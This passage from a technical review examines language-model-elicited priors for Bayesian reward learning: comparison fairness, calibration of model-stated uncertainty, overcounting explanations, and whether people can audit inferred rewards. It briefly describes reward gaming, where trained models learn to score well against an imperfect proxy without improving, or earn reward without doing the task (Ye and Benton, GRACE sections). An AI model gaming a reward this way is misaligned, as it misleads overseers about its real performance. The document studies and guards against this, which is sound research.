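One error from the audit could easily carry over to reward weights. The language models tended to give the effect of each feature by itself instead of its effect with the others held fixed. On the California data, this accounted for 97% of the squared error in the centre. Reward weights are also effects with everything else held fixed. A language model trained on accounts of drivers avoiding country lanes might give scenery a low weight, although these drivers like the view and only dislike the extra time. Telling the model to hold the other features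 fixed, and giving it the correlations between them, barely helped on the real California data. Arcanjo and colleagues' questions similarly hold other features fixed. For instance, they ask what a traveller would pay for one kind of train over another if time and cost were identical. Questions about money may be easier for a language model than questions about standardised coefficients, but nobody has tested whether they prevent this error.

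Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people would have to be surveyed to get a prior as good as the language model's. They fitted a hierarchical model, which learns from a survey how preferences vary across people, to surveys of increasing size. It took about six to forty surveyed people to match the language model's prior on log-loss, depending on the dataset, and at most about six to match it on accuracy in all datasets but one. Much of the reduction in human answers therefore comes from avoiding the survey that a designer would otherwise have to run before the first user arrives. A company with records from a few dozen earlier customers could get a prior of similar quality without a language model.

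When no survey exists, updating an elicited prior still seems better than asking a language model to predict each choice directly, with the person's earlier choices in its prompt. In the same tests, direct prediction was up to 18 percentage points less accurate and never significantly better.

There is also some evidence of a crossover in a live service. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) tested two elicited priors in a system that estimates how likely users are to click on each comment. Compared with a uniform prior, the "content prior" raised the click rate by 7.76% for comments with 10 to 49 views but lowered it by 4.16% for those with at least 200. The "gender prior" raised the click rate in both groups, by 9.51% and 3.07% respectively. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the priors also influence which comments reach 200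 views. The clicks also come from many users, whereas MAPLE learns from one.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Mahmud and colleagues gave MAPLE an instruction and comparisons but gave B-REX only comparisons, so any method that could use the instruction would start with an advantage. The result shows that the instruction was valuable, but not that a language model's prior is the best way to use it. A form with ten sliders, one for each feature, would collect much the same information as the "clear" routing instructions, and the answers could set the centre of an ordinary bell-curve prior.

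Instructions also take effort to write, which a count of comparisons leaves out. If writing one takes as long as answering five comparisons, MAPLE after five comparisons should be compared with B-REX after ten. In routing, MAPLE would still do better, because the instruction alone gave better results than ten comparisons. In HomeGrid, MAPLE with most of the language models was about as accurate as B-REX when each had five comparisons, so counting the time spent on the instruction could put MAPLE behind. Participants in Hirota and colleagues' study took slightly less time to make a remark than to answer a comparison, but each remark concerned only one feature.

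This objection matters less to someone choosing a system to use, because people often say what they want before answering any questions, so the instruction takes them no extra effort. The comparison with B-REX is a fair test of whether to use instructions at all, but not of how to interpret them.

The learning curves for weights to words have the same problem, because they leave out the effort of editing. Handa and colleagues avoided it by giving every version of OPEN the same five minutes, which accounts for both the number of questions and the time each one takes.

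### Better inference without language feedback

B-REX dates from 2020, and newer Bayesian methods learn faster from comparisons alone. Better inference might also save some of the human answers that a language prior saves.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which keeps a distribution over neural reward functions. Keeping such a distribution usually takes a lot of computation because even a small network has thousands of parameters. PreferenceEKF briefly trains a network on a few labelled comparisons and records how its parameters change. It then extracts 200 directions that capture most of the change and represents the distribution as a Gaussian over positions along them.

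After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the curve without retraining on earlier answers. The filter approximates the nonlinear Bradley-Terry likelihood by a straight line near the current estimate. The program can also draw 100 reward functions with little computation and use them to find the question with the highest expected information gain.

Zhou and Biyik tested 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, maze navigation and twirling a pen with a robot hand. PreferenceEKF predicted the answers as well as or better than four other Bayesian methods, and ran about five times faster than the usual approach of training several networks. But those answers were synthetic, and none of the methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from crowd workers. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the workers, whose differing preferences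 can't be represented by a single bell curve.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply a similar idea to a small language model's reward function. They represent uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution over only the roughly 512 parameters of the final layer. The program uses this uncertainty to choose which two responses the annotator should compare, mixing comparisons of closely matched strong responses with comparisons whose outcome is uncertain.

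| Comparisons | Standard method | Best Bayesian setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 63.5% |

The figures are the share of unseen preferences that the reward function predicted correctly. The researchers picked the best setting after seeing these results, which exaggerates the gain, but every setting they tried beat the standard method. The gain is hard to convert into a number of comparisons saved because the standard method's accuracy didn't rise with more data. Another reward model labeled the comparisons in place of a person.

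In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) claim the largest saving. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters and matched the result of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Their method updates the reward function and the language model as answers arrive, and uses uncertainty about rewards to choose which responses to compare. They also predict a thousandfold saving by extrapolating to a million comparisons. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated all the choices.

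The tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues is larger than any that an elicited prior has produced, but their method learns from thousands of answers, whereas MAPLE is meant to serve one person after about five. Better questions and updates cannot help before the first answer, when a prior matters most. A system could use both approaches, though their advantages might partly overlap, since a good prior leaves less to learn from well-chosen questions.

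Some of these methods also use language models' knowledge. Asghari and colleagues, like Cercola and colleagues, build their reward functions on pretrained language models, which supply features learned from text. This resembles the view that a language model should provide the features and people the weights, except that these features have no names. Only PreferenceEKF's main experiments use no such knowledge.

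### Written feedback when training language models

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, offer some evidence from tasks where quality is hard to define. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, giving each piece of work a detailed written assessment and a score.

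Scoring every output this way would take around 100,000 assessments. Ye and Benton instead trained a smaller proxy model to imitate the expert and used its scores for most of the training. They paused periodically to collect new assessments, because a model trained against an imperfect proxy eventually learns to score well without improving.

When the proxy learned from the full assessments, Haiku 4.5 matched the improvement direct scoring would have given, with a tenth of the assessments. Qwen3-8B achieved about 80% of that improvement with as few as a twentieth of the assessments, or all of it with a third. Any proxy that replaces most of the expert's work reduces the number of assessments, so these reductions don't measure the value of language by itself.

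A more relevant test compared proxies trained on the same number of assessments, with and without the written comments. The proxy trained only on scores became misleading within 200 training steps after every update, while the one trained on full assessments stayed reliable much longer. Training on the comments alone worked as well as training on both comments and scores. This suggests that an explanation provides useful information that a score does not. However, the proxy trained on text also writes out its reasoning before giving a score, which may explain part of its advantage.

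Putting the feedback in the proxy's prompt, which is closer to what MAPLE does, worked less well. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the recovered improvement from 8% to as much as 35%. For Haiku 4.5, the recovered improvement was about 35%, no better than the 39% from a prompt without feedback. The examples and grading instructions may have contained little information that the stronger model didn't already have.

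Ye and Benton's results therefore support written feedback, but provide little evidence about elicited priors. Their system has no explicit prior or posterior, and they ran each method only once or twice. Their expert is also a language model, which can write pages of comments without the fatigue a human would feel. A human expert might give ten scores in the time it takes to write one detailed assessment, and the study doesn't measure which would be the better use of that time.

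### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would recruit people with preferences of their own, such as drivers choosing between real routes, and give each method the same amount of their time. The features, the likelihood and the rule for choosing questions should be the same throughout, so that only the prior differs. At least five versions are needed:

| Version | Source of the prior | What it would test |
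|---|---|---|
| No language | Data-adjusted bell curve centred on zero | Whether better inference is enough |
| Task only | Language model that sees the task description | The value of general knowledge |
| Own instruction | Language model that also sees the person's instruction | The full method |
| Someone else's instruction | Language model that sees another participant's instruction | Whether the personal content matters |
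| Sliders | The person's own rating of each feature | Whether the language model is needed |

The time spent on instructions and sliders should count along with the time spent on comparisons. Each participant would make some choices that the program never learns from, so that the researchers could compute accuracy at every point. Each participant would also rate the route that the planner finally recommends, because average accuracy can be good even when a few recommendations are terrible, as happened with GPT-4o mini in HomeGrid.

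The results should include the share of people for whom the elicited prior made things worse, as well as the average number of answers saved. If the sliders work as well as the instruction, the saving comes from asking people directly what matters to them, and designers could get it without a language model. If another person's instruction works almost as well as their own, most of the benefit comes from general knowledge about drivers. About 30 comparisons per person should be enough to see whether the curves meet, since B-REX gradually caught up with MAPLE by about that point in the routing simulation.

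## Whether the model's stated uncertainty can be trusted

The spread of a prior determines how much a person's answers can move the estimate away from the prior's centre. Suppose a language model guesses a weight of 0.2, while the person's answers point to 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.24 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.68 if it is 0.4. The same wrong guess does much damage only when the prior is narrow. A narrow prior can also make a program stop asking questions too early.

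The spread should match how often and how far the centre is wrong. A prior with this property is calibrated, so its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. A designer can get a spread from a language model in three ways:

- **Scatter across repeated samples.** This measures only the randomness in generating the text, which can be close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong.
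- **A stated range or standard deviation.** The language model generates these numbers as it generates any other text, and nothing forces them to match its record of errors.
- **Disagreement between models.** This reveals only the mistakes that the models don't share, and they have learned from much of the same text.

### Ranges and standard deviations

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for an estimate and a 95% interval on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. Letting the models reason for longer made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but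 the intervals did not contain the true value significantly more often.

Newer models may do better, since more capable models did. The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the gap. At least one asked for a "confidence interval", which in survey statistics usually describes sampling error, so a model may have given the margin of error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty.

Models can overstate their uncertainty as well as understate it. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, had six models state full probability distributions for 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. The distributions were too narrow for finance and health but too wide for jobs. Wider distributions reliably indicated larger errors only for the health questions. Changing the temperature, the system prompt or the way of asking made little difference.

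In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for a moderately informative and a weakly informative set of priors, and for their confidence in each set. One task was to predict heart disease from six variables. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the priors and what the data implied, where lower is better.

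| Language model | Moderately informative | Weakly informative | Confidence in the moderately informative set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 65% |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 60% |

All three models got the direction of every effect right. But two were more confident in the set of priors that fitted worse, and the third suggested weak priors so wide that they were almost useless. Multiplying every stated width by the same factor would therefore improve some priors and make others worse. In Zou and Liu's audit of regression priors, the stated 95% intervals covered from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients.

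Hobor and colleagues corrected their intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen them. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They say the intervals needed to be two to five times as wide, but under their formula the corrected interval extends two to five original widths on each side of the estimate, so it is four to ten times as wide.

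One recommendation is to use at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. By the accompanying formula, a 95% interval needs at least 19, because with fewer, no finite width guarantees that coverage. For a route planner, a known answer would be an earlier traveller's true weights, which can only be estimated from many comparisons.

A poorly calibrated prior can still be useful. Renda and colleagues combined one model's priors with five records from each dataset, and this was more accurate than using a nearly flat prior with the same records about 70% of the time in all three subjects. With 30 records, the figure was 82% for finance but only 50% for health. These percentages don't measure how much less accurate the elicited prior was when it did worse.

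### Repeated samples and other models

Zou and Liu measured how similar the errors were across the language model's answers. They subtracted the true coefficients from each answer's estimates, then calculated the correlation between the resulting lists of errors. A correlation near 1 means that if one answer puts the effect of income too high and the effect of location too low, the other answers do the same.

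Errors had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated draws and 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrases of the prompt. They were almost as strongly correlated between two models from different companies, at 0.89 to 0.99. The models mostly gave round numbers, but adding small random amounts to undo the rounding barely changed the correlations.

If the errors were independent, averaging 20 answers would make the typical error about 4.5 times smaller. If the errors correlate at 0.95, averaging 20 equally noisy answers reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.05 independent ones would. Consistent with this, Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 draws instead of using one changed the distance from the truth from 1.15 to 1.16 on the California housing benchmark with simulated prices, and left it at 0.72 on the diabetes data.

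Models with highly correlated errors can still differ in accuracy. A newer model, gemini-3-flash-preview, was about 40% closer to the truth than claude-opus-4-7 on the California benchmark, yet their errors correlated at 0.96. Much of the agreement between models on this benchmark came from their shared tendency to report each feature's effect by itself. With that component of the error removed, the correlations between models fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78.

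Answers can agree even when the model has no relevant knowledge. Without feature names, claude-opus-4-7 gave the same default prior every time, so the scatter was zero. If every model takes "an easy trip" to mean a quick one, neither repeated sampling nor trying a second vendor's model will reveal the mistake. Consistent with this, Arcanjo and colleagues found that scatter was a poor choice of width for priors on consumer preferences.

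Zou and Liu used only one frontier model, so they could not test whether frontier models from different companies share errors to the same extent.

### Multiplying priors that share a mistake

A designer who has several elicited priors may want to combine them by multiplication, as one multiplies the likelihoods of separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a language model gives K bell-curve priors for a weight, with centres m₁ to m_K and the same variance s. Their product is another bell curve:

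centre = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) / K

variance = s / K

If the priors have independent errors of variance s and nothing else is known about the weight, this is the correct posterior. Zou and Liu's theorem covers the case where all the centres also share a bias b. As K grows, the combined centre approaches the true weight plus b, because averaging removes only the independent errors. The variance still shrinks as 1/K, so the probability that a credible interval contains the true weight falls towards zero.

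For example, suppose the true weight is 0.8, but every prior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Priors multiplied | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Contains 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.89 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | No |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.41 to 0.59 | No |

The share of coefficients inside the 90% intervals also fell with real answers when Zou and Liu multiplied 20 priors from one model instead of using one. It fell from 76% to 10% on the diabetes data and from 42% to 0% on the California benchmark.

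On a test with randomly chosen true coefficients, the multiplied prior's log-loss was 0.111 higher than a standard bell-curve prior's with 20 training rows, and the gap grew to 0.138 with 100. The multiplied prior was so narrow that the data barely changed its estimates, while the standard prior's estimates kept improving.

A safer method, moment matching, averages the stated variances and adds the variance of the centres, so the result doesn't narrow as the number of draws grows. On the same test, its excess log-loss fell from 0.046 to 0.028. Zou and Liu also tried a hierarchical pool, which allows for a different bias in each model. In principle, repeated draws from one model then don't make the prior too narrow, but the pool can't detect a bias that all the models share.

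MAPLE avoids this error because its sampled-weights formula averages the distances to the samples. Summing them instead would multiply K priors, so each extra sample would narrow the prior.

### The case from earlier work

Two earlier studies, both using models that are now old, are more favourable to elicited priors. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) used a language model to rephrase two parts of a prompt ten times each, making 100 combinations. For each combination, a language model produced a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The prior is a mixture of the resulting 100 bell curves. Because a mixture adds the curves instead of multiplying them, it doesn't become narrower with each new prompt, and it can keep two conflicting interpretations as separate peaks.

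The strongest evidence comes from private data on people living with dementia, which the language models could not have memorised. The task was to predict urinary tract infections from home sensors. With about 15 labels, the elicited prior reached an accuracy that an uninformative prior needed another 220 days of data collection to match.

This is good evidence that the priors were useful, but better predictions don't show that the spread was right. The baseline was a bell curve of fixed width centred on zero, which can be easy to beat. With 20 training rows from the diabetes data, which both studies used, Zou and Liu's elicited prior had 13% less error than this fixed prior but barely beat a zero-centred prior whose width came from the data. Averaging 60 draws from 20 paraphrases did not make their prior's centre more accurate.

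*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), the other study, tried to avoid stated numbers altogether by inferring GPT-4's prior from chains of predictions. For example, a prompt gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 78, the next prompt used a new age drawn at random between 1 and 78. The study ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each. If GPT-4 answers by sampling from a Bayesian posterior, this procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and the answers eventually follow GPT-4's prior.

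The resulting priors looked similar to those psychologists obtained from people with the same method. Zhu and Griffiths also used the priors to predict GPT-4's judgements about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error for these causes.

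Even if the method works perfectly, it recovers the beliefs implicit in a model's answers but doesn't show whether those beliefs are calibrated. An overconfident model would yield an overconfident prior.

The assumption that language models perform Bayesian updating on evidence in their prompts is doubtful. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families and release years failed to update accurately on such evidence when used without reasoning. Capstick and colleagues found that the models they tested only inconsistently approximated Bayesian inference. These findings support the design of their method, AutoElicit, in which the language model states a prior and a separate program updates it.

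### When an explanation repeats the choice

Treating dependent evidence as independent also causes trouble when a person ranks two routes and then explains the choice. For example, the traveller might choose the safer route A and, when the planner asks why, say "because it's safer".

Safety is A's only advantage on the planner's list, so anyone who chose A and had to justify it would probably say "safety matters most", whatever their weights. The explanation adds almost no evidence about those weights beyond the choice itself. But a program that treats the choice and the explanation as independent might also multiply in the likelihoods used earlier for that statement (0.70, 0.20 and 0.05).

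| Weights (safety, speed) | After the choice | After the explanation, given the choice | After the explanation, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Treating them as independent makes the program more certain than three separate answers in favour of A would.

Explanations are more informative when a choice has several possible reasons. If route A is safer and also runs along a lake, "because it's safer" helps to distinguish a cautious traveller from one who likes the view. The correct likelihood is P(L | C, w), the probability of the remark given both the choice and the weights. It is close to constant across weights when the choice has only one plausible reason, but varies with them when there are several.

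MAPLE multiplies its language and comparison terms, so it can overcount in this way. Its experiments measured accuracy and cost, which don't directly show whether it was too certain. One remedy would be to show the language model the two routes and the choice, and ask how likely someone with each set of weights would be to give that explanation. A cruder remedy is to raise the explanation's likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the cautious hypothesis would get a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.84. Choosing the right power would require data on how much information people's explanations add to their choices.

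### Learning the width from the data

A program can keep the centre elicited from the language model but estimate the prior's width from the data, rather than use the model's stated spread. Zou and Liu choose the width that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior distribution of the weights. This favours a narrow prior when the data are consistent with the elicited centre and a wide one when they are not.

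When the features vary independently, the best variance has a simple formula:

prior variance = average squared gap − σ²/n

The program estimates the prior variance by squaring the gap between the elicited centre and the estimate from the data alone, averaging over all the coefficients, and subtracting σ²/n, the part that noise would produce. If the result is negative, the program sets it to zero. With σ² = 1 and 20 data points, noise accounts for 0.05. An average squared gap of 0.30 then gives a variance of 0.25, and the final estimates lie 83% of the way from the elicited centre to the data-only estimate. If the average squared gap is 0.04, the variance is zero and the program keeps the elicited centre.

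With at least five independent features, this method has a lower expected total squared error than a flat prior, however wrong the centre is. It isn't guaranteed to do better than a sensible bell-curve prior centred on zero.

A zero variance also means complete certainty, which the data rarely justify. With 20 training rows, the 90% intervals from learned widths contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients across four benchmarks. Intervals from the stated widths contained 60% to 81%, and their coverage was higher on three of the four benchmarks. Learning the width limits the damage from a wrong centre but often makes calibration worse.

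### Mixing in a broad prior

Another option is to combine the elicited prior with a broad one:

P(w) = a × elicited prior + (1 − a) × broad prior

Here a is the probability that the program initially assigns to the elicited prior. After each answer, Bayes' rule increases the probability of whichever prior predicted that answer better.

Zou and Liu tried both remedies on the test with randomly chosen true coefficients. The table gives the increase in log-loss over a standard bell-curve prior centred on zero.

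| Training rows | Stated width | Learned width | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 35 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

With 20 rows, learning the width cut the harm to about a quarter, and the mixture roughly halved it again. The standard prior was hard to beat because it was close to the distribution the researchers had drawn the true coefficients from. Compared with a prior with four times the variance, neither remedy did measurable harm, but using the stated width still did.

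Both remedies lose some of the benefit of a good elicited prior. On the three benchmarks where the language model's centre helped, the stated width gave 0.5% to 2.5% less error than the learned width with 20 rows of data. The mixture kept 88% of the available gain on the diabetes data and 92% on New York house sales.

Zou and Liu also tried a rule that either accepts or rejects the elicited centre. On datasets chosen after they had fixed the rule, its error was up to 13.9% above that of the best method, compared with at most 7.5% for the mixture, partly because the rule accepted a harmful prior for air-quality data every time. The mixture avoids this all-or-nothing decision, but it doesn't reliably identify a bad prior either. In the test with random coefficients, it still gave the wrong prior a probability of about 0.54.

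### With only a handful of comparisons

MAPLE is designed to learn a person's wishes from about five comparisons, far less data than Zou and Liu's remedies had. Each answer is only weak evidence about which prior to trust. Suppose the elicited prior assigns a probability of 80% to one answer in each comparison, while the broad prior assigns 50% to both. If the person gives the answer favoured by the elicited prior in four of five comparisons, the odds in favour of that prior rise by a factor of only 2.6.

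Even so, a mixture can protect a user from the start, because the broad prior keeps other hypotheses plausible. In the earlier misreading, the cautious, balanced and hurried hypotheses have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, although the traveller is cautious. The table shows the probability of the cautious hypothesis as the traveller repeatedly answers "A is better". The mixture gives equal initial weight to the wrong prior and a uniform one.

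| Answers | Wrong prior alone | Mixture | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The mixture passes 0.81 after four answers, so the misreading adds one answer instead of three. If the language model had read the remark correctly and given 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the mixture would save one answer instead of two. With errors of this size, an elicited prior saves answers on average only if it is right more than 60% of the time when used alone, or more than half the time when used in the mixture.

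Learning the prior's width from five comparisons is less promising. The simple formula compares the elicited centre with an estimate from the data alone, and five comparisons can't determine ten weights. Zou and Liu's method is also only approximate for the logistic model that comparisons follow. In a simulation without a language model, the learned width grew as the centre became less accurate, but with 20 data points it still did no better than a fixed width.

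The missing evidence would have to come from other travellers. A company could elicit a prior for each of several dozen earlier travellers, estimate their weights from long series of comparisons, and measure how far the elicited centres were from those estimates. After subtracting the error in the estimates, it could use the typical gap as the width for the next traveller. The share of badly misread instructions would suggest a starting value for *a*. The company would need to recheck both figures whenever the language model, the prompt or the kind of user changed.

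## Whether people can read, check and correct the inferred reward

A company can use records of earlier travellers to estimate how often its planner infers the wrong preferences, but it can't tell from those records whether the planner is wrong about the person now in the car. That person might notice the error if the planner displays the inferred weights before it chooses a route. A cautious traveller who sees "safety 0.2, speed 0.8", for example, can object. This is a major argument for building reward functions from named features instead of training a neural network to score trajectories.

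Researchers call such reward functions interpretable, a word that covers three separate claims:

- People can read the reward function, because it is a short list of named weights or a program.
- The names are accurate, so the number labelled "safety" measures what people mean by safety.
- People who read it can find mistakes and repair them.

Whether a list of reward features is readable, whether its names are accurate, and whether people can spot mistakes in it each need separate evidence, because a readable list can have inaccurate names and people may overlook mistakes even when every name is accurate. A neural reward model trained on comparisons usually isn't readable, because it has no named features.

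### Named weights

A person can inspect MAPLE's list of weights before the planner uses it. Mahmud and colleagues call the inference process "fully interpretable" and say a human can audit it thoroughly and give the feedback needed to improve it.

An audit might have caught GPT-4o mini's badly wrong weights in HomeGrid. Suppose someone's main request to the robot is to keep things off the stove, but the inferred list gives the stove almost no weight. They could see the mistake without technical knowledge. If a neural reward model had the same fault, they would probably discover it only when the robot put a plate on the stove.

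Nobody has tested whether people catch such mistakes in MAPLE, since its experiments used only simulated people. "Fully interpretable" is also too strong, because a person can easily read only the list of weights. The language model chooses the first weights by a process that nobody can inspect, and the mapping model uses embeddings to calculate how scenic a route is.

Even the list of weights can be misread. A weight of 0.2 on a feature that runs from 0 to 100 can matter far more than a weight of 0.8 on one that runs from 0 to 1. The routing features include both time and speed, so a preference for arriving early might appear as a high weight on either. And if the planner assigns equal probability to the traveller being cautious or hurried, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), which looks like a confident finding that the traveller cares equally about safety and speed.

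### Explanations as tests

REVEALE, an earlier system that shares two designers with MAPLE, gives people a more active part in checking the inferred reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates it with a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian walking two dogs. In the recorded trajectories, drivers always stop for people with dogs, but no recording shows a dog alone. Several reward functions fit these recordings equally well, and more comparisons between the same recordings could not tell the functions apart. One ignores dogs, another rewards stopping only for people who have dogs with them, and a third rewards stopping for people or dogs. A fourth rewards stopping for everything, including a plastic bag.

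The procedure is as follows:

1. The program calculates a posterior from comparisons, using the B-REX likelihood, and takes the most probable reward function.
2. A human tester picks a situation from the recordings. The program shows the reward it assigns there and how much each feature influenced that reward.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the program draws another reward function from the posterior and explains the same situation with it, and the tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning.
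4. The program updates the posterior and repeats the tests until the reward function passes them all.

If the car has learned to stop only for people with dogs, the explanation gives the feature "dogs" a low weight. The tester can infer that the car might not stop for a dog alone, even though no recording shows a dog alone. Comparisons can't expose this error without a new recording, which might be dangerous to make.

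The tester's judgments, E, have their own likelihood in Bayes' rule, P(E | w). For weighted sums of features, this is a positive constant if the weights agree with every judgment and zero if they don't. Suppose the traveller has said "A is better", so the cautious, balanced and hurried hypotheses have probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The traveller then rejects the planner's explanation that safety has four times the weight of speed, and prefers the explanation that gives them equal weight. Only hypotheses with weights closer to (0.5, 0.5) than to (0.8, 0.2) keep a nonzero probability, so the probabilities become 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

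The traveller's one judgment has eliminated the cautious hypothesis, which had been leading, and no finite number of noisy comparisons could have done that. But if the traveller misunderstood the explanation, no later answer can restore the hypothesis. A likelihood that allowed for mistaken judgments would avoid this problem, which MAPLE's range prior also has.

Whether people can spot an error also depends on the type of explanation. The gradient measures how the reward changes as each feature changes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same in every situation. A saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient, which removes the sign. A reward that makes a car seek out pedestrians would have the same map as one that makes it avoid them, though the reward shown beside the map might reveal the error.

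This kind of explanation also works for neural networks, so people can partly inspect a neural reward model. But the model's gradient varies between situations, so approval of the explanation in one situation is little evidence about the others. The explanation is also only as readable as the network's inputs. A tester who understands an input named "dogs" would not understand one of the 64 unnamed numbers in B-REX's Atari experiments.

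Mahmud and colleagues report that REVEALE was effective in five domains. Their method assumes that the tester can work out which features make a situation good or bad. It therefore assumes much of the third claim, that people can use what they read to find mistakes.

### Reward functions written as code

A program can express conditions that a list of weights cannot, such as "open the red door before the blue one". Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward function in Python. The method learns from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons:

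1. The language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. A program measures how well each function gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others, such as those from an agent acting at random.
3. The program selects functions to revise, favouring the better ones. The language model receives the code, some of the states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
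4. The program keeps the best functions and repeats the revision step, for up to 100 rounds.
5. In some tasks, an agent trains on the best function, and its behaviour joins the negative examples. This can reveal ways of earning reward without doing the task.

The result is one best program. The search keeps a population of about 20 along the way, but their spread isn't a posterior.

The main benchmark was BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. The table gives the success rates of agents trained on three rewards. GAIL, the neural alternative, trains a network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's and uses the network's output as the reward.

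| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Many tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE matched the true reward on most of the 20 levels with far fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Their results were closer on simulated walking robots, and GAIL did better on the humanoid, the most complex body, with 200 demonstrations. Code is also poorly suited to images, which a neural reward model trained on comparisons can take as input directly.

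Sapora and colleagues report that GRACE's functions perfectly separated expert states from the negative examples on every BabyAI task, yet some functions were still wrong or hard to learn from. In the two-door task, the language model often wrote a function that ignored which door was opened first. In a task about sorting coloured balls, the function sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A reader who knows the task could notice that the code never checks the order of the doors or the position of the balls. Sapora and colleagues report that adding a suitable negative example then repairs the function, but they did not test whether people find such errors by reading the code.

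One of their published functions, which rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone, is more than 200 lines long. The agent earns a little for opening the right tab, more as correct digits appear, and 100 points when the digits match. According to a comment in the code, matching digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started. If the code finds no duration in the instruction, it defaults to 60 seconds. Both choices are easy to question once found, but most phone users couldn't find them in the code because they can't read Python.

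Another published function shows that comments can be wrong. It rewards a simulated one-legged robot for hopping, and one line has the comment "Bonus for negative feature 0". As printed, the line adds twice the smaller of zero and the feature's value, so a value of −1 adds −2, which is a penalty. Across all the lines that use this feature, a value of −1 still lowers the reward by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for a value of +1. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for this task nevertheless scored 2,143, against 2,212 with the true reward, so good performance doesn't guarantee accurate comments.

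### A feature with the wrong name

People can check the hopping robot's code line by line, but a wrong label is harder to spot when a learned model computes the feature. Suppose the route planner learned its "safety" score from towns where the slow streets were also the safe ones, so the score is really 1 minus speed. The traveller is cautious, and the planner has correctly inferred weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed.

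| Route | Speed | Actual safety | Learned "safety" | Score with actual safety | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Motorway with separated lanes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Narrow lane with blind bends | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

Comparisons between A and B can't reveal the fault. The learned safety scores for the two routes are both too low by 0.2, so the difference between the scores is correct and every answer has the effect it should. A traveller who audits the weights will also approve them, and the planner will then recommend the narrow lane.

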